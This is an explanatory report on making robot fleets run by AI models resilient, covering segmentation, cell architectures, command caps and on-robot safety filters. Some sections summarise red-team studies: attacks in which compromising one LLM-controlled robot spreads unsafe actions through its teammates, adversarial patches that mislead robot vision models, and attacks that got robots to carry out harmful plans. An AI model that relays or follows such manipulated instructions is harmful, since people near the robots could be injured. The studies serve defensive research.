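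Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a narrow arrangement of this kind. Gemini Robotics, a Google model, operates the company's robot dog Spot through a few small programs that let it move between locations, take pictures, and identify, grasp and put down objects. The model cannot change a speed limit through these programs, but it could still use them to do damage, for example by putting a hot pan down on a sofa.

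The company's engineers also found that short descriptions such as "take a picture" did not produce the behaviour they expected, so they had to add detail. The robots in a fleet might all work from the same descriptions, in which case one careless sentence would introduce the same fault in every robot.

### When robots mislead one another

A whole team of robots can still go wrong without a central server. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated teams that had no central planner. A language model controlled each robot, and the robots coordinated by messaging each other. The teams patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital where they had to respect privacy, or escorted dangerous cargo. The attacker could talk to only one robot, in ordinary language, and tried to get the whole team to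 break its rules.

The May 2026 study recorded 832 unsafe events. Messages passed on by other robots triggered 512 of them (61.5%), and the robot that the attacker spoke to triggered the other 320. In 44.2% of the events, the attacker's influence had travelled through at least three robot-to-robot steps, and in 10.3% through at least five. With the model Kimi K2, compromising the whole escort team took an average of three rounds.

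A model's ability to refuse harmful requests did not reliably protect its team. GPT-5.1 got a perfect score on a separate security test, yet it scored 0.62 out of 1 for how far unsafe behaviour spread among the other robots, compared with 0.69 for the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. This may be because a request from a teammate looks more legitimate than one from a stranger.

Kimi K2's "obedience" score of 1.00 in the escort task sounds worse than it is, because it means only that the first robot carried out every harmful request it had already accepted. All the tests took place in simulation, and models newer than GPT-5.1 may behave differently.

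Under central control, a bad order can reach every robot in a single step. In these teams, the robots had to accept it one after another, which gives an operator time to notice and a chance to block the messages. But a central planner has fewer points of entry to guard, whereas an attacker could approach any robot in a team whose members message each other. Huang and colleagues did not compare the two designs and name central planning as a subject for future work.

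### Using more than one model

An operator could put different models on different robots so that one model's mistake does not affect them all. This is the usual remedy for monoculture, but each model needs its own tests. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails dangerously in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, engineers need about 30,000 tests without a dangerous failure. At two minutes per test on a real robot, that is 1,000 hours of robot time. A second model needs another 1,000 hours, and each major update to a model may require testing that model again.

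Whether splitting the fleet between two models is worthwhile depends on how the harm grows with the number of robots that fail. Suppose it grows with the square of that number, as in the example of stranded robots waiting for tow trucks. Either model can fail, but each failure affects half the robots and does a quarter of the harm, so the expected harm is halved. If the operator can afford only 30,000 tests in total, though, each model gets 15,000, and the failure rate that the tests can rule out doubles to 1 in 5,000. At the highest failure rates the tests allow, the expected harm is then the same as with one model. The largest possible failure still affects only half as many robots, which may be reason enough to use two models if a failure of the whole fleet would be a catastrophe.

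The calculation also assumes that the two models fail independently. An operator who replaced half of a fleet's OpenVLA models with UniVLA would get little protection against the patches that Pang and colleagues designed, because both models were built from the same parent model.

Using models with different parents reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. A patch designed on OpenVLA itself, using another method, reduced the success rate of the unrelated π0.5 to 83%, lower than any patch designed on π0.5's own parent did. Models with different parents may also have learned from the same recordings. Feng and colleagues place training data from many types of robot in the same layer as the cloud services that link a fleet to its shared models.

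It may be cheaper to use one well-tested model for movement and an unrelated one to check it. Pang and colleagues suggest comparing what the robot model appears to detect with the output of an independent object detector, but they did not test this. A checker that only stops the robot is easier to assess than a second model that moves it, but a checker that stops robots too readily could halt the whole fleet.

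### From the laboratory to working fleets

Most robots in today's largest fleets are less exposed than these experiments suggest. A warehouse drive unit follows routes from a fleet manager and does not act on instructions written on a flyer. Foundation models are more relevant to general-purpose arms and humanoids, which factories are only beginning to use. Jiang and colleagues mention Figure AI's humanoids, which have handled sheet metal at BMW, and expect people to supervise such factories and deal with exceptions.

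The attack success rates also don't measure the danger to people. A patch that makes an arm miss a bowl counts as a successful attack, though the result is usually only an unfinished task. OpenVLA completes only 69% of its simulated tasks even without interference, so a company would be unlikely to let it work unsupervised, and a more reliable model might be harder to disturb. But simulations can miss the most serious consequences of a wrong movement, because a simulated arm cannot injure anyone.

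Real robots also see a scene from different angles and in different light, which could prevent some shared mistakes. Pang and colleagues varied the position, angle and brightness of their patches and still got large effects, but only in simulation and on still photographs. The demonstrations by BT6 and VicOne used real robots but did not measure how often the trick works. To find out how many robots fail together, researchers would have to show the same misleading image to a group of real robots running the same AI model and count the failures. The result would help estimate β, the share of failures with a common cause, for robots that share a foundation model.

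## Dividing a fleet so that one fault cannot reach all of it

A fleet with two AI models can still depend on one server, one network and one set of passwords. Segmentation means dividing a fleet and its networks so that a fault in one part cannot reach the others. It reduces the number of robots that fail together, though it doesn't make any part less likely to fail. Segmentation helps most where harm grows faster than the number of failed robots, as with stranded cars waiting for tow trucks.

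### Networks and the links between them

The simplest division separates the robots' network from the office network. If robots and office computers share a network, an infected laptop in accounts may be able to send messages to a forklift. MiR, which makes hospital and warehouse robots, tells customers in *Evaluate cybersecurity* to check whether its robots can be reached by anyone on open Wi-Fi, by every employee, or only by the staff who operate them. It recommends separate network segments, with firewalls between them that pass only authorised traffic.

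Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies give similar advice for all equipment that controls physical processes. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* describes how a contractor who logs in to service one machine on an undivided network can reach all the others. In a finely divided network, a sensor may exchange messages only with its own controller. An operator could likewise allow each robot to reach the message broker and the update server but no other robot. This would stop an infection from spreading between robots over Wi-Fi, but not over Bluetooth, which bypasses the site's network.

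If each site has its own fleet manager, a crash or a bad map at one site leaves the others running. Sites still need links to the maker or head office for updates and repairs. NCSC recommends opening these links only from inside the site, so that the firewall can refuse all connections that start outside. Bogle and Corpuz say Agility's robot platform follows the same rule. When an outside engineer needs access, NCSC recommends ending the connection at a gateway in a buffer network and having the gateway relay it to the machine.

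However, this rule covers only who starts a connection. Once a site has opened a link, commands can travel back through it, so an intruder who controls the central hub may still reach every connected site. A site can send status reports out through a data diode, hardware that carries data in only one direction, but a cloud-based fleet manager also has to send orders in.

### A separate key for each robot

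Each robot needs its own credentials, which the Yarbo mowers lacked, and a limit on what they allow, which the Shark vacuums lacked.

VDA's suggested message addresses make such limits easier to set. Each address contains the robot's manufacturer and serial number, so the broker can restrict a robot to addresses that contain its own serial number. Cybus, an industrial software company, explains in a set-up guide how to give the robots and the fleet manager separate roles, each with only the permissions it needs. The fleet manager's key remains the most dangerous one to lose because it must be able to command every robot. If each site has its own fleet manager, each of those keys can be limited to one site.

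Bogle and Corpuz list unique, short-lived and revocable identities among the core requirements of Agility's platform. A stolen key that expires after 24 hours is useful for a day at most. But the service that renews the keys is another layer shared by the whole fleet. Suppose every robot renews its 24-hour key after 12 hours, at times spread evenly over the day. If the renewal service fails, no robot is locked out for the first 12 hours. After 18 hours half the fleet is locked out, and after 24 hours all of it is. A longer key lifetime gives engineers more time for repairs, but also gives a thief more time to use a stolen key.

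### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, provides a method for deciding where to divide a system. A *zone* is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a *conduit* is a group of communication links between zones. Every piece of equipment belongs to either a zone or a conduit.

Part 3-2 of the series, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), describes the method. Engineers first define the system, its perimeter and every point of access. They estimate the worst consequences of an attack and divide the system into zones and conduits. If the risk is higher than the owner will tolerate, they assess each zone and conduit in detail, set a target security level for it and choose protective measures. Finally, the owner has to approve the result.

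IEC tells engineers to separate business computers from control equipment, and to separate safety-related equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices that connect through outside networks. A hypothetical hospital might end up with these zones:

| Zone | Equipment | What may leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | Staff computers | Delivery requests to the fleet manager |
| Fleet control | Fleet manager and broker | Orders to robots, requests to lifts and doors |
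| Robots | Delivery carts | Status reports to the broker |
| Building | Lifts, doors and ventilation | Replies about lifts and doors |
| Visitors | Technicians' laptops | Diagnostic commands to one robot for an agreed time |

Almost every cart is both wireless and safety-related, so it falls into two of IEC's categories. One useful boundary is inside the cart, between the main computer, which is on the wireless network, and the safety controller, which stops the wheels.

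According to *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026), a survey of security standards, the strongest protection belongs at the boundaries between zones. NCSC recommends checking that messages crossing these boundaries have the expected structure and values. If the hospital's conduit rejects any speed limit above 2 metres per second, it will stop a 15 that should have been 1.5, but not a 1.9 that should have been 0.9. The device that checks the messages also has to decrypt them, so an intruder who takes it over can read and perhaps change them.

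The method leaves a lot to judgement, and IEC writes that there is "no simple recipe". *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) cites Jaatun and colleagues' criticism that there is little guidance on building conduits. It adds that a zone's target security level doesn't specify which network rule an engineer should write. Worked examples for robots are also hard to find. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) presents an assembly line with five network levels, in which each robot has its own segment to a control station, but the line is a synthetic test case.

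### Ten thousand robots in twenty cells

Cloud companies use a similar idea called a cell. The Amazon Web Services guide *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) defines a cell as a complete copy of a service that can work without the other copies, and compares cells to a ship's watertight compartments. A thin layer of software, the router, only directs each request to the right cell.

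Suppose an operator divides 10,000 robots into 20 cells of 500, each with its own server. A fault confined to one cell then reaches 500 robots. But if all the cells use the same login service and the robots can't work without it, a fault in that service still reaches all 10,000.

Suppose also that each server fails once a year on average and each login service once every ten years, that these failures are independent, and that each one stops every robot that depends on the failed part. The last column shows harm, which is assumed to grow with the square of the number of robots stopped, as in the tow-truck example, and is scaled so that the undivided fleet's harm is 100.

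| Design | Outages per year | Robots stopped per year | Largest single outage | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 server, 1 login service | 1.1 | 11,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 20 servers, 1 login service | 20.1 | 11,000 | 10,000 | 14 |
| 100 servers, 1 login service | 100.1 | 11,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 20 servers, 20 login services | 22 | 11,000 | 500 | 5 |

The expected number of stopped robots is the same in every row. With 20 servers, the operator has an outage every two or three weeks instead of about once a year, but nearly all are small. If each outage lasts an hour, two servers will be down at the same time only about once in 23 years.

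Most of the remaining harm in the second row comes from the login service, although it fails only once in ten years. Giving each of the 20 cells its own login service therefore helps more than dividing the fleet into 100 cells that still share one.

AWS argues that cells can also reduce the total time lost, because engineers can test a cell at its maximum size, which is rarely practical for a whole large service, and can diagnose and repair a small cell more quickly. These advantages are plausible, but AWS sells the computing that cells run on and gives no measurements in its guide. AWS also warns that cells add complexity, which can itself cause failures.

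The right size for a cell depends on how much harm the operator and the public services can handle. The ten tow crews in the earlier example can clear 20 cars an hour. If all 500 robotaxis in a cell stalled, the crews would need 25 hours to clear them. If the city needs its streets clear within two hours, a cell should have no more than 40 cars.

The operator also has to decide which robots share a cell. AWS asks whether it is better for all customers to have a 5% failure rate or for 5% of customers to have a 100% failure rate. If each cell covers one city district, one failure could leave a district full of stopped robotaxis. If every district has cars from all 20 cells, the same failure stops about one car in 20 across the city, which is much less likely to block a road. But an intruder in one cell would then have access to cars all over the city. In a warehouse, the robots in one aisle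 need a common traffic plan, so the site is usually the natural cell.

### Finding what the cells still share

To check whether cells are really separate, an operator can list everything a robot needs to start, log in, take an order and install an update, and then add everyone who can change those things. Each item on the list that serves more than one cell can fail in two ways:

| Shared item | If it stops working | If it is wrong or an intruder controls it |
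|---|---|---|
| Login service | Robots and staff cannot log in | The intruder can enter every cell |
| Settings database | Nobody can change a setting | Every cell gets the same wrong speed limit |
| Update channel | Repairs cannot reach the robots | Every cell gets faulty software |
| Administrator's account | Nobody can make urgent repairs | One stolen password opens every cell |
| Cell router | Orders do not reach any cell | Orders go to the wrong robots |

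Engineers also need to test the list. They can disconnect one cell from each shared item in turn and see whether its robots keep working. They can then change a harmless value, such as a label on a map, and count the cells where the change appears. If it appears in more than one, a harmful change could spread the same way.

Google missed a connection of this kind in 2025. According to its incident report, which Ventrata has reprinted, engineers had released new code region by region. The faulty part didn't run during that release because only a certain policy change could trigger it. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The program then crashed in every region, because the regions' separate copies of it all used the same policy data.

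Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had the same weakness (Cloudflare, 2026). It released new software in stages but sent new settings instantly to data centres in hundreds of cities. On 18 November 2025, one bad setting disrupted its network for over two hours, and on 5 December another caused about 25 minutes of disruption to 28% of the applications it serves. Cloudflare has since begun releasing most settings gradually. It has also divided some services into independent copies for different groups of customers, and it sends changes to the copy for non-paying customers first.

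Cloudflare also found that its engineers needed the company's network to log in to the tools for repairing that network. It built backup login routes for 18 key services and practised using them with more than 200 staff in April 2026. Robot operators can have the same problem if the technicians who repair the login service have to log in through it. Single sign-on, which lets staff use one company login for many programs, makes this easy to overlook. Automated Warehouse's *MiR Fleet Enterprise includes scalability, cybersecurity features for mobile robots* lists single sign-on among the security features of MiR's fleet manager. It does improve security in one way, because an employee who leaves loses access everywhere at once.

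Some boundaries do limit how far a fault spreads. According to Google Cloud (2026), a fault on 20 August 2026 disrupted many Google services for 2 hours and 22 minutes, mainly in the Oregon region, though the company's status page also lists "Global" among the affected locations.

Backup arrangements can also spread a fault. Google Cloud has reported that one of its European zones, which are groups of data centres within a region, went offline. Automatic systems redirected its work to neighbouring zones, which then ran out of capacity, and customers across the region had errors and delays. AWS warns that cells are meant to contain a failure, not to take over from one another. If a malformed order crashes one robot server, sending the order to the next server could crash that one too, so it may be better to let the first server's 500 robots wait.

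These are data centre failures, and public reports with measured results from a robot fleet divided into cells are hard to find. The evidence shows how companies with skilled engineers overlook a shared layer, but it can't show how well cells protect people from moving machines.

### Limits on a single command

Cells limit how far a fault can spread by accident, but a head office may still need to command several cells at once. The head office can keep that authority and still put limits on it.

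The most direct limit is a cap on how many robots one command may move. The system also has to cap how many robots can be moved in a given period, since a faulty program could send 100 commands in a second. If orders can reach only 100 more robots every ten minutes, a wrong order takes 16.5 hours to reach a whole fleet of 10,000. Staff who notice the mistake after 25 minutes can stop the order when it has reached only 300 robots.

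Automated tasks need caps too. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare had another outage after it tried to automate the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. The automation was part of its safety programme and was meant to replace risky manual work (Cloudflare, 2026).

An operator can require a second person's approval for orders that affect the whole fleet. If an intruder has a 1% chance of stealing any one manager's login, the chance of stealing two is 1 in 10,000, provided the thefts are independent, which they aren't if both managers use the same hacked login service. Approval also becomes a formality if the second person sees only an approval button, so the request should state how many robots will move, at which sites, and what will change. A ten-minute delay before the order takes effect gives staff at each site a chance to object.

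NCSC recommends granting access only when someone needs it and removing it afterwards. An engineer who needs to control robots for two hours a week would then have that power about 1% of the time. An intruder with an old password couldn't use it, though one who is already on the engineer's computer could wait for those two hours. NCSC also advises that monitoring and analysis systems should not be able to give commands. A program that charts battery levels, for instance, doesn't need to be able to start a robot.

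Something outside the fleet manager has to enforce these limits, because a cap inside it does nothing if the fleet manager has a bug or an intruder controls it. A separate program at each site can count incoming orders and hold back any above the limit.

These limits can obstruct an emergency response, so operators need a "break-glass" procedure that lets authorised staff bypass the normal controls. NCSC says every attempt to use it should set off the highest level of alarm. In a fenced warehouse, where stopping is nearly always safe, orders to stop can have looser limits than orders to move. On a motorway, however, an attacker could cause harm by ordering every car to stop immediately.

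### Monitoring a fleet and cutting off a site

An operator also has to notice a fault before containing it. Bogle and Corpuz say Agility's platform requires measurements, logs and traces of the robots' software in near real time, as well as connections that auditors can check later. They prioritize fast detection and recovery over preventing every failure. Their slides describe requirements but don't report how quickly the company detects faults.

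MiR recommends continuous automatic monitoring of the fleet manager's audit logs, which record who did what. It is unclear whether customers do this. RoboticsTehnologis asked a robotics forum in *Do warehouse AMR operators actually monitor their fleets for security in production?* The only person who replied, who was involved in a project to improve robot security, could not answer. This is very weak evidence, but better evidence is scarce.

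Staff who detect an intrusion may have to cut off a site. NCSC advises operators with several sites to plan for isolating one site and for isolating many, in case an attacker has reached a part they all share. If the network is properly segmented, staff can remove a single supplier's access and leave the robots working; otherwise, they may have to disconnect everything from outside. *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a report by the security company Recorded Future, advises operators to plan for removing a whole robot fleet in an emergency and to find out what the stoppage would cost before they discover a flaw.

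### The price of more servers

According to AWS's *Cell deployment*, dividing a service can turn one copy into tens, hundreds or even thousands, and releasing software to them is "a very complex challenge". Factories already struggle to update fewer systems than that. They often put off security updates because installing one can stop production, according to SwRI's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Connected Industrial Robotics*.

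Splitting a fleet of 10,000 robots into 20 cells, each with its own server, makes an intruder more likely to find a way in somewhere. If each server has a 2% chance of missing an urgent security update, there is a 33% chance that at least one stays exposed, compared with 2% for a single server. But if the cells are truly separate, the intruder gets only 500 robots. Without that separation, the extra servers add expense and make the fleet easier to attack.

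NCSC also favours dividing networks, but it recommends bringing remote access together in one well-protected gateway because many improvised connections are hard to keep secure. A single gateway for all sites would be another shared layer. Giving each site its own copy of a standard gateway avoids a shared outage and a shared password, though every copy would have the same design flaws.

Coordination also suffers when cells divide a single work area, because no fleet manager then tracks all the robots in it. Smaller groups also need more spare robots. Suppose each of 20 cells needs 480 robots on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, and demand in each cell varies independently. A reserve of two standard deviations is 44 robots per cell, or 880 in total. If any robot could work in any cell, about 200 would be enough, because a busy day in one cell often coincides with a quiet one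 in another. Division requires few extra spares when the cells are warehouses in different cities, because they couldn't share robots at short notice anyway.

Dividing a fleet makes emergency orders slower and less certain. A recall of all 10,000 robots has to pass through 20 servers, and if each has a 99% chance of handling it correctly, the chance that all of them do is only 82%. Staff need to be able to see which cells have not confirmed the order, and each site needs someone who can stop the robots by hand.

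A single hospital with 20 carts would gain little from splitting its fleet further, because the carts share the same corridors and lifts. It gains more from keeping its server, passwords and update approval separate from those of the maker's other customers.

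## Giving each robot the power to refuse a command

Dividing a fleet limits how many robots a wrong order can reach, but the robots it reaches will still obey it. A local veto lets a robot refuse or limit a command, whoever sent it. Ali and colleagues conclude that cloud-controlled machines need a certified fallback on or near the machine. ROSA, a system by Jiang and colleagues, moves its AI models to a shared server but still leaves emergency stopping on the robot.

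A veto can be as simple as a button or as complex as a program that recalculates every movement. Simpler vetoes are easier to trust but account for less of the situation.

### Buttons, scanners and speed limits

An emergency stop is a button, usually red, that a person presses to stop a machine. In a good design it acts on the motors through its own wiring, so it works even if the software has frozen. Some machines cut the power at once. Others brake before cutting it, which is better for a vehicle with a tall load. The button stays down until someone releases it, and the machine then needs a separate command to start again. A remote command should not be able to re-arm the machine while the button is down. A researcher said this was possible with the Yarbo mower.

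A stop button on each robot works only if someone is close enough to press it. If 50 warehouse robots malfunction at once and a worker needs 20 seconds to reach and stop each one, the last robot runs for almost 17 minutes. A single button for the whole site is much faster, but it relies on a radio link that all the robots share. Engineers can design the link so that the robots also stop when the signal disappears, but then they all stop whenever the transmitter breaks.

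A laser scanner or bumper triggers a protective stop without human action, and the robot may drive on by itself once the way is clear. Scanners on industrial vehicles commonly measure distance in one flat plane a little above the floor, so they detect legs well but can miss a table top or the raised forks of another truck.

A safety-rated controller can enforce limits while the robot keeps working. It typically has two processors that measure wheel speed separately, and it stops the motors if the speed is too high or the measurements disagree.

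For robot arms, the limit can apply to force or energy. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes safety software for an arm that works next to people. The software limits the energy of an impact to 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move away, 0.014 joules for a trapped hand and 0.001 joules for an eye. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 3 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 42, 10 and 2.6 centimetres per second. A limit chosen for handing over blocks would therefore be far too high for feeding a patient with a fork.

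### Checking a plan before the robot moves

Fixed limits can't catch an order that is dangerous because of its content, such as an order to park in front of a fire exit, if the robot drives there at a safe speed. To catch it, the robot needs rules to check the order against. Checking is fairly easy if the order names a place on a map and the robot has its own list of forbidden places, but harder if the robot takes instructions in ordinary language.

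In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe RoboGuard, a checker for such robots. A language model applies general rules, such as not harming anyone, to the robot's current map and produces precise conditions, for example that the robot must not enter an area where a person is standing. A conventional program then rejects the robot's plan if it breaks any of these conditions. The model that writes the conditions never receives the user's messages, so an attacker who misleads the planning model cannot use the same words on the checker.

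The researchers tried to make a robot do seven kinds of harm, including running into a person and blocking an emergency exit. In simulation, their strongest attack got the robot to carry out 92.3% of the harmful plans without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal workings, the rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, the attack succeeded on all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and on none with it. The remaining failures in simulation came from missing or unsuitable conditions in cases where the checker had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon.

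*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) lists several similar checkers, including SafePlan and SELP. SafePlan screens the request before planning and verifies the finished plan, while SELP applies its rules as the model writes the plan. But Feng and colleagues point out that checks on text don't establish whether an action respects the limits of the hardware and the surroundings. For example, "Go to the kitchen" is a safe plan, but the robot may drive there too fast.

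### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance means supervising a complex system while it runs and intervening before it becomes dangerous. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for robots with learned software because nobody can fully verify such software in advance.

The best-known form of this safeguard is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. A complex controller runs the robot most of the time, and a much simpler one, which engineers can analyse thoroughly, serves as a backup. A monitor checks the robot's state, switches to the simple controller when danger is near, and switches back afterwards.

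The monitor must switch early enough for the simple controller to recover. Engineers therefore calculate a set of states from which recovery is certain. Often they can prove recovery for only some of the states from which the controller would in fact recover, and the smaller the proven set, the sooner the simple controller has to take over. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge the usable set by keeping several simple controllers in reserve and choosing between them. Their system kept a physical robot safe on its path when they injected faults and when the complex controller had learned by imitation.

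Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested Simplex on a small four-wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. A neural network drove the rover along a laboratory corridor. When the laser scanner detected an obstacle in the outermost of three zones, the simple controller capped the speed at 1.5 m/s. An obstacle in the middle zone lowered the cap to 1 m/s, and one in the innermost zone stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop.

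When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it began to stop within 100 milliseconds, the interval between two laser scans. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover swerved more than usual, but the zones limited its speed near the walls and it reached the end of the corridor. The attack did not try to break into the part of the computer that enforced the zones, so the test doesn't show whether the rover would be safe from an intruder who did.

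### Braking for a person ahead

A veto doesn't have to reject an order completely. Suppose the server orders a robot to drive at 2 m/s, and a person is standing 1.5 metres ahead. The robot brakes at 1 m/s² and takes 0.2 seconds to react. To stop from a speed *v*, it needs

distance = 0.2*v* + *v*²/2

At 2 m/s this is 2.4 metres, so the order is unsafe. Setting the distance to 1.5 metres and solving for *v* gives 1.54 m/s, the highest speed from which the robot can still stop in time. The veto cuts the order to that speed and keeps lowering the limit as the gap closes:

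| Distance to the person | 2.4 m | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest safe speed | 2.00 m/s | 1.54 m/s | 1.23 m/s | 0.82 m/s | 0.29 m/s |

This works only if the robot isn't already exceeding the limit. If it is driving at 2 m/s when someone steps out 1.5 metres ahead, it will hit them at about 1.3 m/s even with full braking. The calculation also assumes the person stands still. If they are walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the limit at 1.5 metres drops from 1.54 to 0.57 m/s.

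A control barrier function turns this reasoning into a general rule. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) of the robot's state *x*, which includes its position, its speed and the obstacles around it. The function is positive when the robot has room to spare and zero at the edge of danger. In this example, *h* is the distance to the person minus the stopping distance. The filter allows only commands for which

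d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers set. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the rule allows it to shrink, and at zero it must not shrink at all. A robot that starts with *h* ≥ 0 and always obeys the rule therefore never crosses the edge.

Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s when the person is 1.5 metres away. It needs 0.7 metres to stop, so the margin *h* is 0.8 metres. If α is 2 per second, the margin may shrink by 1.6 metres per second, and the robot may still accelerate by up to 0.5 m/s². If α is 1 per second, the margin may shrink by only 0.8 metres per second, and the robot has to start braking at about 0.17 m/s². A low α makes the robot slower but leaves more room for errors. At 1.54 m/s and the same distance, the margin is zero, and the rule requires braking at 0.89 m/s², which this robot can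 do.

The filter passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces any command that breaks the rule with the closest permitted one. The calculation is fast enough to repeat many times a second. In *VLSA* (2025), a filter of this type for robot arms took about 0.36 milliseconds per step.

Jäger and colleagues note that a filter can cause chattering, in which the command jumps rapidly back and forth. Simplex avoids constant small corrections but can hand over control too early or for too long.

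### Rolling balls and wall switches

In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) rolled balls at a Unitree Go2 robot dog that had to avoid them using its own laser sensors. They compared a barrier filter that accounts only for the present moment, a predictive filter that plans a short way ahead, and the two combined. They also tested all three on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The table shows how often the robot avoided a collision.

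| Test | Barrier filter | Predictive filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dog, one ball at 1 m/s | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot dog, one ball at 1.5 m/s | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Robot dog, two balls at 1 m/s | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Robot dog, three balls at 1.5 m/s | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Humanoid, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The percentages seem to come from about ten trials each, so a ten-point gap means little, but the difference between 30% and 100% is hard to attribute to luck. The barrier filter failed when a ball came faster than the robot could move away, and the predictive filter failed because it updated its plan too slowly. A speed of 1.5 m/s is a brisk walking pace, so a person in a hurry could cause the same problem.

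Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, tested a filter that could veto a human operator's commands. The operator wore a virtual-reality headset and steered the arms of a G1 humanoid robot towards one of two unpowered switches on a wall. The filter kept the robot's tool at least 5 centimetres from the other switch. If the filter found no safe command in time, the arm held its position.

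In each of 12 rounds, the operator also deliberately pushed the tool towards the wrong switch, and the robot never operated that switch. It operated the right switch in 10 rounds, and failed to in two rounds where the operator had just changed the target. With only 12 rounds, the true rate of operating the wrong switch could still be as high as 22%. The robot mapped the switches only once, before it began, so the filter could not have protected someone who reached in later.

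### Filters around learned models

A filter can also limit a robot foundation model without retraining it. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) added one to π0.5, and the share of collision-free runs in simulated tasks with obstacles rose from 23.1% to 91.2%. The filter covers the whole arm and anything it is holding. When the researchers left out the held object, the share fell to 76.7%. They also retested the filter from *VLSA*, which guards only the gripper, and got 73.0%.

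A robot can avoid collisions and still fail to finish its task. π0.5 completed its task without a collision in 52.1% of runs with the new filter, 54.4% with the older filter and 18.3% with no filter. Wilkinson and colleagues also showed a real arm putting a banana into a bowl twice while a person and a ball kept getting in its way, but they did not measure its success rate.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* provides better measurements from real hardware. Learned models controlled an arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into a mouth. The measured trials of the fork task used a printed face. Without a filter, the arm was outside its safety limits 56% of the time on average and exceeded them at least once in every run. With the filter, it always stayed within them. The average success rate was almost the same, at 79% without the filter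 and 80% with it. Each combination of task and model was run 30 times.

The filter in these tests slows the arm but keeps it on its planned path. Before each short movement, it checks that the arm could still stop safely afterwards. If not, the arm carries out the last stopping movement that passed the check. On the sorting task, braking on the path achieved 80% success, compared with 43% for a barrier filter that pushed the arm aside. The detours took the arm to positions that the model's training data didn't cover, and the model often couldn't recover. *VLSA* reports the same problem.

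This suggests that reducing speed is usually the better way to restrain a learned model. Slowing down doesn't help when a fixed obstacle blocks the path, because the arm then has to go around it or wait.

### A veto that one number can switch off

In the braking example, the veto relies on a stored value for the robot's braking deceleration. If an update changes this value from 1 to 2 m/s², the highest permitted speed at 1.5 metres rises from 1.54 to 2.08 m/s. The server's order to drive at 2 m/s then passes unchanged, although the robot still needs 2.4 metres to stop. If the fleet manager can edit the value, one wrong entry disables the veto on every robot.

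The value can become wrong even if nobody changes a setting. A robot moving at the "safe" speed of 1.54 m/s needs about 2.7 metres to stop on a wet floor that halves its braking. Nesti and colleagues had to set their speed zones by experiment because the rover's wheels slipped on the corridor floor.

A veto also depends on the robot's sensors. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared ways of turning laser measurements into a map of obstacles. A standard method marked only 25% of the space occupied by a rolling ball, while theirs marked 98%. With the standard map, the same filter could drive the robot into a ball while calculating that it was a safe distance away. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute some of their remaining collisions to obstacles that the cameras did not detect and to objects that slipped in the gripper. RoboGuard likewise needs an accurate map of people and places.

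The problem is worse when software has to work out what is hazardous. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters that are given their safety rule in words. The filters reduced collisions, but the collision rate stayed high on two tasks, grabbing and wiping, when the filter had to find the hazard in camera images.

A filter that corrects a robot's commands can work better with two types of sensor. Louis (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, trained such filters for a humanoid's walking commands and also ran them on a real G1 humanoid. Collisions were fewest when the filter used both a camera and a laser sensor. But a learned filter is itself a model, so robots that share one can all fail in the same situations.

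### Stops that nobody needed

Suppose each robot in a fleet of 1,000 stops needlessly once every 100 hours. The fleet then has ten needless stops an hour. If it takes five minutes to walk to each robot, check it and restart it, one person spends 50 minutes of every hour doing this. A manager under pressure may be tempted to widen the limits or switch the veto off.

Designers face the same temptation. Nesti and colleagues made the rover's side zones smaller than a cautious design would have, because larger zones would have caused too many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. This was reasonable at the network's normal speed of up to 1 m/s, but it leaves less room for error at higher speeds. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the simple controller had to stay in control for at least 12.45 seconds after each switch, so a brief problem could slow the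 robot for much longer than the problem lasted.

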